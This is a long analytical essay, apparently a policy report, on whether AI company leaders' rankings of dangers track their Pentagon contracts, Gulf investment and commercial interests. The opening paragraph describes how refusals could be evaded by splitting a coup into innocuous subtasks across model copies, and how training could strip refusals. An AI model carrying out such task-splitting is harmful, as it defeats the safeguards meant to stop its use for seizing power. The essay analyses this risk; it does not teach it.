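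These bans are broader than the frameworks but probably easier to get around. To refuse, a model has to recognise what it is being asked to do. Someone planning a coup could divide the work into ordinary tasks, such as summarising messages, planning patrol routes and drafting orders, and give each to a different copy of the model. A request for a nerve gas recipe is much easier to recognise. Whoever controls a model's training could also remove its refusals. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models, but some of its specialised models follow different rules. A government customer may also negotiate its own contract terms.

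### Low priority or hard to test?

The frameworks may leave out seizure of power and war because the companies consider these dangers less important, or because, as with Amodei's proposed testing law, a test can't measure a danger that depends on who controls the model.

OpenAI's criteria support the second explanation. OpenAI sets a threshold only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship would be irreversible but hard to measure in advance. It also might not count as severe, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regime could take away everyone's freedom without causing either. War would not meet the 2021 criterion unless AI made a new kind of attack possible, because armies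 could already kill thousands of people before then.

Anthropic's case is even stronger evidence that a company may set no threshold for a danger its chief executive takes seriously. Amodei helps decide what goes into Anthropic's policy, and he has written that seizure of power is probably a greater worry than terrorism. Yet the policy has two thresholds for terrorism and none for seizure of power.

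The difficulty of testing is only a partial excuse. Companies could test some of the abilities a dictator would want, such as picking out dissidents from millions of messages or steering large numbers of drones. Google DeepMind is trying to measure manipulation, which is at least as vague. A rule also doesn't have to be based on a test. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a model is used, because it applies once people rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems. A company could write a similar rule for a model that commands weapons, or one that only a single government may use.

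Google DeepMind's framework doesn't cover seizure of power, and we can't tell from the framework why. Hassabis rarely discusses the subject, so he may rank it low, but we would expect the same framework from a company that feared dictators and didn't know how to test for that danger. OpenAI is easier to fault. When Altman named concentrated power as one of the two ways AI could go very badly, in September 2026, his company had already said it was rewriting its framework. If the new version has no rule about who may control OpenAI's most powerful models, the difficulty of measuring the danger will be a weak excuse, because OpenAI can choose its customers and limit its own executives without running a test.

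## Whether the rankings follow military and government business

Since 2024, all three companies have chosen to supply the US armed forces. In 2026 the Pentagon made the same demand of each, and they responded differently. The contracts and the leaders' statements are dated, so readers can check whether the leaders' warnings changed when their companies' customers changed.

### How the three companies came to work for the Pentagon

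Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words, but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

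Altman published his article about authoritarian governments in July 2024, between those two decisions. The timing looks convenient, because an argument for American leadership in AI also supports selling AI to the American government. But in February 2023, eleven months before the policy changed, he had already warned about an autocratic regime with a lead in superintelligence.

Google's position on military work had further to move. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed footage from military drones. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind signed a separate public pledge that year never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

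On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its own pledge. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and his co-author wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Ten days later, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quoted him saying that "Western democratic values are under threat". He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and that Google could help most with defences against cyber and biological attacks.

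American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for them and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

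In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with all three companies, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). That sum is trivial for Alphabet and not large for the other two. The contracts probably matter much less to them than the goodwill of a government that controls chip exports, sues monopolies and may soon regulate AI.

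### The two uses Anthropic wouldn't allow

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two it had always had. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording.

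Amodei explained the two refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. On surveillance, he repeated his January argument that the law hasn't caught up with AI, and added that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

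His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to run them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. He also said the weapons needed oversight that doesn't yet exist. Only the surveillance refusal follows directly from his fear that democracies might abuse AI, because a company without that fear might still refuse to supply unreliable AI for weapons.

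On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Around this time an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes press reports that the operation was the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

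On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused on 26 February.

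The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

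### The argument that influence over a model is a risk

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route of appeal. The Pentagon's first argument, made by Michael, was that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. The government stopped relying on this after Anthropic replied that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic trains each new version and could secretly build its own moral and political judgements into it.

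The District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. The judge found that the relevant law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Many other suppliers could also slip unwanted changes into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

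On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law is broader, and covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon had "ample support" for the designation. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. It also found that Anthropic's lack of an off switch didn't help the company's case, because the military will need new versions and Anthropic shapes how each behaves. On free speech, the majority disagreed with the California judge, and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

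Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning would apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer that trains a model influences what it will refuse to do. OpenAI runs its own safety filters on the Pentagon's work and can update them at any time, which gives it more continuing control than Anthropic had. If the risk depended only on influence over a model, OpenAI would pose a greater risk than Anthropic, which differed in refusing to drop two restrictions.

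The government still has a point, because a private company that decides what an elected government's army may do has some of the uncheckable power that Amodei himself worries about AI companies holding. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei answered that Anthropic wanted no say in particular operations and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That is a good answer as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers. A company also has far less power over its customer when it openly declines to sell something than when it secretly alters what it has sold.

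On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) suggested that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but the wider federal ban has no legal force.

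### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI and Google both accepted a version of the wording that Anthropic refused. Both say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human control, but their contracts protect those positions to very different degrees.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lawful uses | Refused | Accepted, with added conditions | Accepted |
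| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban | Ban only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | Company can't see or block uses | Company keeps control | Company adjusts them at the government's request |

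OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company's deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is partly right. Anthropic's limits were only written terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military.

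OpenAI's wording on weapons is much weaker, though. Its ban on using the models to direct autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules already require human control, so it adds little. OpenAI argues that a weapon would need the model on board, which a cloud service can't provide. But a model in a datacentre could still choose targets and send them to a drone over a network, if the connection held.

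The surveillance clause is stronger. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The ban addresses the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave some room for argument, and OpenAI has published only part of the contract.

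OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI as potential adversaries adopt it too, and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies. It asked the government to offer every company the same terms and said that Anthropic didn't deserve its designation. But Hegseth had told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers, and OpenAI confirmed this by signing when it did.

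Google expanded its military work in steps. Gemini powered GenAI.mil when the Pentagon launched it in December 2025, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million staff, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. On 27 April it amended its contract to allow classified work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls these terms more permissive than OpenAI's. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google has to remove any safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

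In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* in Tom's Hardware. Reviewers could judge the drones because their purpose was obvious, but Google may never learn what the military does with a general model on a classified network.

### What the protests changed

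OpenAI's agreement led customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign, Nolan reports. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The new surveillance wording came three days after the original agreement. OpenAI presented it as a clarification that both sides wanted, but the speed suggests the protest helped bring it about.

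Google's employees had less success in opposing their company's classified deal. Nearly 600 signed a letter against it before it was final, and the number later rose to about 1,000. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. In May, DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise over the military contracts, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

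Yet a petition was enough to end Google's part in Project Maven in 2018. More people signed that one, over 4,600 according to TechSpot, and at least 13 resigned. Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened their position and that Google has closed many of the internal forums where they used to organise. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms by April 2026, and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

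Alex Turner, a research scientist, resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, and Google signed a few weeks later. This is only Turner's side, and he couldn't see what Hassabis told Google's other executives in private. But it suggests that Hassabis didn't consider limits on military use urgent enough to pursue the proposal himself.

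Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and a court brief supporting Anthropic. He left in August to start a company with several colleagues, and Google is investing in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon deal.

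### What the refusal cost and what it may have bought

Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it to express doubts, and one partner had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

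A company asking a court for protection has a reason to give a high estimate of the harm it faces, and the March injunction prevented much of the damage. But the appeals court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Investors still bought the company's shares in November, so they seem to have thought the harm was bearable.

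What Amodei expected when he refused is better evidence of his sincerity than what Anthropic eventually lost. Hegseth had made his threat two days earlier, so Amodei knew he was risking far more than a $200 million contract. He may have doubted that the Pentagon would carry out the threat, because no American company had ever received the label and the military relied on Claude. But he took a serious risk to keep a safeguard against abuse by his own government, and a leader who avoided warnings that could hurt his business would have given in.

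Anthropic may have gained enough from a better reputation to make up for its losses, but outsiders can't tell, because no published figures show how many customers or researchers it gained. The boycott of ChatGPT shows that some customers cared about the issue. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage debate about AI's dangers. Turner, who then worked for a competitor, later wrote that at Anthropic "ethics won" over profit and pressure, and such praise helps a company recruit. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations.

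The private emails are evidence against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted publicity. Amodei was defending the same two limits in December, before the press coverage began. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, an offer that a company seeking a public fight would be unlikely to make.

The emails don't rule out a worry about losing staff. Anthropic said in court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Some of its researchers joined because of that purpose and might have left without it, which could have hurt the company more than losing a contract. Amodei's principles and his need to keep good researchers may therefore have favored the same decision, but only because the company had hired people who shared his fears.

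### Did the customers change the warnings?

All three companies say that democracies need their AI because authoritarian rivals will have AI too. A leader who wanted government contracts would say this, but a sincere leader might too, so it is more useful to compare when the leaders stated their rankings with when their companies took on military and government work.

Anthropic's public warnings followed its business to some extent. A few weeks before the company received its $200 million award, Clark told the House China committee about authoritarian states but didn't mention abuse by the US government. Amodei's essay naming democratic governments as the second most worrying actors appeared in January 2026, after Anthropic and the government had been arguing for months. Perhaps he found this easier to say once relations were bad. But Anthropic had written the two limits into its terms when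 relations were good, so it didn't invent the fear for the dispute.

After the designation, Amodei became more conciliatory. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He offered the Pentagon Claude at nominal cost during the transition and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with it than differences. He kept the two limits and in June went further, proposing that governments never use autonomous weapons at home.

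Anthropic's fear of China has also cost it money. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is his own figure, and the decision may also have pleased Washington, but a company that warned about China only to win sales would have kept those customers.

Altman wrote less about authoritarian states as OpenAI's military work grew, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if Pentagon business had shaped his ranking. He wrote most about them in 2024 and early 2025, when that work was small. Two months after the classified deal, he was warning about a handful of companies and didn't mention China.

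Altman has said less about what the customer itself might do. In June he listed governments among those who might gather too much power, but didn't say which ones or how. OpenAI has a third limit, which Anthropic didn't ask for, on automated high-stakes decisions such as a "social credit" system, so the company has evidently thought about repression by governments. But it accepted the Pentagon's main demand and strengthened the surveillance clause only after people protested. Altman's concern about concentrated power hasn't yet led OpenAI to turn down a government at a comparable cost.

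Hassabis mentions the threat to democracy mainly when he is explaining military work. He raised it when Google dropped its pledge and again when TIME asked whether he had compromised. TechSpot reports that in January 2026 he told staff he was comfortable supporting democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. When interviewers ask what he fears most, he still talks about bad actors and uncontrolled systems. The contracts seem to have changed how he defends Google but not how he ranks the dangers.

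His defence covers much less than Google later sold, which was any lawful use on classified networks. The military's uses of those networks include planning missions and selecting targets. Turner points out that Google can't weigh benefits against risks, as Hassabis says it does, if it doesn't know what the military is using Gemini for. Hassabis may not have had the final say, because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its cloud business also had a stake in the deal. The contract is therefore weaker evidence of Hassabis's beliefs than Anthropic's refusal is of Amodei's.

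## Whether the rankings follow commercial interests

The Pentagon's contracts are small compared with the companies' other business. Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If the leaders shape their warnings to make money, we would expect the warnings to please customers and investors, or lead to laws that hurt competitors.

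### Do warnings sell AI?

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone could regulate it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies filed confidentially to sell shares within the same two weeks. This raises the suspicion that investors who hear that AI might overpower humanity will conclude that it must be worth a lot.

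The timing of the warnings is weak evidence, because both companies had been issuing them for years and some were bound to fall near a share sale. If Anthropic had thought fear attracted investors, it would probably have said more about existential risk in its prospectus.

Some people in the industry think the warnings do harm. Angelo (2026) reports that in April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to datacentres. Amodei replied that the public was distrustful mainly because the industry had failed to deliver the benefits it had promised.

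Few other companies have copied the supposed sales technique. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies say publicly about AI risks, estimated that 62% acknowledge none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, but companies in general rarely mentioned misalignment. AI developers know more about the risks and may face more lawsuits over them, so sincerity isn't the only possible explanation for their candour. Still, most large companies seem to have decided that talking about AI risk wouldn't benefit their business.

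The argument that talk of extinction creates hype may also reverse cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

### Counting the words

The *Financial Times* analysed official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives from the first months of 2026. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

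An eightfold difference is too large to dismiss but hard to interpret. According to Digital Today, the counted terms also cover safety, a word a company might use to praise its product. Amodei's January essay, which runs to about 20,000 words and is mostly about danger, probably accounts for part of the gap. The total also doesn't show whether either company worries more about terrorists, dictators or loss of control.

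*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) covers a longer period, analysing 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, first with quantitative measures and then by close reading. But it examines them for excessive trust in technology as a cure for social problems, so it provides little evidence about how executives rank dangers.

The *Financial Times* published its count a week after the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Critics said Anthropic's warnings had helped provoke the ban, which turned out to be temporary. If so, the warnings cost the company foreign business, but Amodei didn't foresee that loss, so it is weak evidence about his motives. The stronger warning he published in September is better evidence, because by then he knew that Washington might act on what he said.

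### How a safety law could hurt competitors

A different charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to this because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials have to learn about it from companies with their own interests at stake.

The same rule can burden a small company more than a large one. If tests and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, an invented figure, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, would spend less than 0.1%. Axios made a similar point about the testing regimes that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis proposed that summer. All three companies already have the lawyers, security teams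 and government contacts that certification would require, while startups and open-source developers mostly don't.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he was responding to a post by Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing".

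Amodei (2025) gave his fullest reply a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety rules. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said he would prefer one federal standard to differing state laws, but that Congress was moving too slowly to wait for one.

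The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, because the small company in the example above would pay nothing until it had grown and could better afford to comply. OpenAI and Google would have to follow the same rules as Anthropic. Tests before release might hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited for approval.

But the exemption doesn't help a large company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Anthropic runs Claude on servers it or its partners control, so it can add a filter if a regulator requires one. Developers of downloadable models can't keep a filter in place, because users can remove it. A law that required effective safeguards on every powerful model could therefore ban downloadable ones in practice, and these are often Anthropic's cheapest competition. Kahn reports that Amodei wants rules that "leave room" for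 these models while dealing with their particular risks, but Amodei hasn't given the details that would show whether this is possible. On this point the suspicion of capture is reasonable, though someone who sincerely feared bioweapons would also worry about models whose safeguards can be removed.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, and a secondhand remark from unnamed people is weak evidence. Sacks complained that a federal regulator would become a "DMV for AI", with long queues of models waiting for approval. He said Amodei thought AI was too powerful to distribute, while he himself thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Sacks has his own interest here, since investors in young companies generally benefit from light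 rules.

### Chips, China and Nvidia

Export controls help Anthropic more directly than safety tests do. A Chinese developer that can't buy enough advanced chips will train weaker models and serve fewer customers. The controls also keep Chinese companies from bidding for chips that Anthropic and its suppliers want.

Anthropic has been fairly open about its competitive concerns. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and other places where it doesn't offer its services. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives a security reason first, that Chinese law can force companies to share data and help the intelligence services. It adds that these customers might use Anthropic's models for distillation (training one model on another's answers) and "compete globally" with American companies.

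But Amodei called for securing the chip supply chain in the Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was small and Chinese models were no great threat to its sales. He argued for chip export controls more urgently after DeepSeek came close to the best American models in January 2025, which either security or commercial concerns would explain. His earlier testimony suggests that he held the belief before it became commercially useful, though he might have seen the competition coming.

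Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls push Chinese companies to develop and buy Chinese chips, and that America gains more if developers everywhere depend on American hardware. In 2025 the company estimated that new controls on sales to China would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter, The Information reported. It expected sales of $45 billion that quarter, so the controls would reduce its sales by roughly 15%.

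Amodei answers that China can't make such chips itself, so the greater danger is "filling the PRC's data centers" with American ones. The dispute depends on how soon China could make good enough chips in large enough numbers, and neither man's financial interest helps to answer that question. The controls gain time if China is many years away from doing so, but if it is close, they achieve little and Nvidia loses a market.

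OpenAI and Google would benefit from controls too, yet Altman and Hassabis haven't campaigned for them as Amodei has. This doesn't settle whether the leaders' positions follow self-interest, because controls could also hurt both companies. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which also wants to use American chips abroad. Google designs its own AI chips and rents out computing around the world, so it has reasons to avoid tighter limits on where the technology can go.

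### What Anthropic has paid for its fears

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban on Chinese-owned customers would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Amodei later gave a slightly higher figure of several hundred million. No published calculation supports either figure.

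By October 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year. If the ban cost $200 million to $300 million annually, that was 3% to 4% of revenue. A year later Anthropic earned that amount in less than two days. The 2025 comparison is fairer, because Amodei made the decision when the company was smaller and couldn't be sure how fast it would grow. The ban was a real sacrifice, but it didn't put the company at risk.

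Anthropic may have hoped for something in return for the lost revenue, such as protection from distillation or favour in Washington. If it wanted favour, it did not get it, since Sacks attacked the company less than six weeks later. Amodei cited the lost revenue in his reply, so the decision did have some public relations value. Protection from distillation is a better commercial explanation, and Anthropic itself gave it as a reason. The episode therefore shows that the company will give up some revenue over China, but not that fear for democracy is its only motive.

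The filters against biological weapons are a continuing expense. By June 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). If half of that went on answering customers, and the filters added 5% to that half, they would cost about $31 million a month, or $375 million a year, which is more than the executive's estimate for the Chinese ban. The real cost is probably lower, since the filters add 5% only for some models.

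A company also has selfish reasons to pay for such filters. An attack planned with Claude could destroy Anthropic, however likely its leaders thought one was. The spending is good evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that Amodei fears it more than his rivals do, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted similar safeguards.

### Money from Abu Dhabi

Anthropic has given up less money over its fear of authoritarian states when those states wanted to invest in it. Semafor reports that the company at first refused money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds. In 2025, Amodei told staff in a message that it would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar.

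*Wired* obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes much of it. Amodei admitted that the investments would "enrich dictators". He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

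MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX invested again in May. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs G42, an Emirati AI company that researchers and journalists have linked to the surveillance of dissidents.

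Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept (*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, 2026) that the investment makes Anthropic's arguments look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. Tokson, who supports export controls himself, suspects that AI companies talk about the national interest to persuade Washington to regulate them lightly. That motive doesn't fit Anthropic well, since the company has spent heavily to support stricter rules.

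Amodei's private message to employees suggests that he believed authoritarian power was dangerous but decided that falling behind his competitors was worse. He told them that dictators would gain and that an investor might acquire "some soft power" over the company. He wouldn't have needed to say this in private if he had invented the fear for the public. He did have to win over staff who cared about the issue, but he could have told them that Gulf states were harmless.

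However, the argument that Anthropic's presence at the frontier is good for the world could justify almost any source of money that keeps it there, and the people who decide which money to accept also own shares in the company. Amodei dismissed the likely accusation of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache". The accusation deserved a better reply, because a reader who has just learned that AI could make dictatorships permanent might fairly ask why a dictatorship should profit from the technology.

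Amodei has a partial defence, because he mainly fears that countries like the UAE might seize datacentres, and a minority shareholder can't seize a model. But he published the essay that ranks these countries below democracies as a threat only weeks before Anthropic announced MGX's investment. Funding rounds take time to negotiate, so the essay and the negotiations probably overlapped. His reasons for the low ranking are sensible enough to stand without a commercial motive, but we can't tell from the timing whether one contributed.

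Anthropic may also supply the same government, which would be harder to defend. The Intercept found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records don't show what anyone used them for, and Anthropic declined to comment. If G42 is a customer, Anthropic is selling AI to a company whose chair runs a monarchy's security services. Yet it refuses to sell to Chinese-owned firms, partly because China's government could make them help its security services.

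### OpenAI and the power of a few companies

MGX also owns part of OpenAI, which has gone further in the Gulf than Anthropic. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a plan for G42 to build a one-gigawatt cluster of datacentres in Abu Dhabi. Amodei worries about datacentres of this kind. Two weeks before the announcement, Altman had warned the Senate that authoritarian AI could prevail over an American-led version.

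Altman's essays since then have hardly mentioned authoritarian states. This fits the idea that he doesn't want to offend a partner, but it is more likely that he meant China by "authoritarian" all along, as many people in Washington do. OpenAI was still making the case for democratic AI to the House China committee in February 2026. If he meant China, that would also explain how he could warn about authoritarian AI and agree to build in Abu Dhabi in the same month.

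His warnings about a "small handful of companies" raise a more obvious difficulty, since he runs one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Altman's remedy is to give everyone powerful AI, which OpenAI sells. Anthropic sells mainly to companies and has limited some of its most dangerous models to selected users. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the industry as divided between spreading powerful AI and containing it, and each company was arguing for roughly what it already did.

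Altman began ranking powerful AI companies as the top danger in April 2026, in a year when Anthropic's revenue was growing severalfold. The next month, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. The timing raises the suspicion that he changed his ranking because a competitor was becoming powerful.

The concern is much older, though. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no important product, and Anthropic wouldn't exist for another three years, so Altman didn't invent the concern to attack Amodei. The rivalry is still a good explanation for why he stresses it now and applies it to people who restrict access.

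Altman has still made no known sacrifice for this concern comparable to Amodei's over China and the Pentagon. OpenAI did give something up when it paused training, but it did so in response to unsafe models, so the pauses are evidence that Altman is sincere about loss of control.

### Why Altman changed his mind about regulation

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 and told it in 2025 that the country didn't need a federal body to help write standards. In between, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

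Regulatory capture explains OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 well. OpenAI was clearly ahead then, and licences would have made it harder for other companies to catch up. By 2025 its lead had shrunk, so it had less to gain from licences. But the government had also changed, and President Trump's officials disliked regulation. Either change could explain why OpenAI reversed its position, and the dates don't show which one did.

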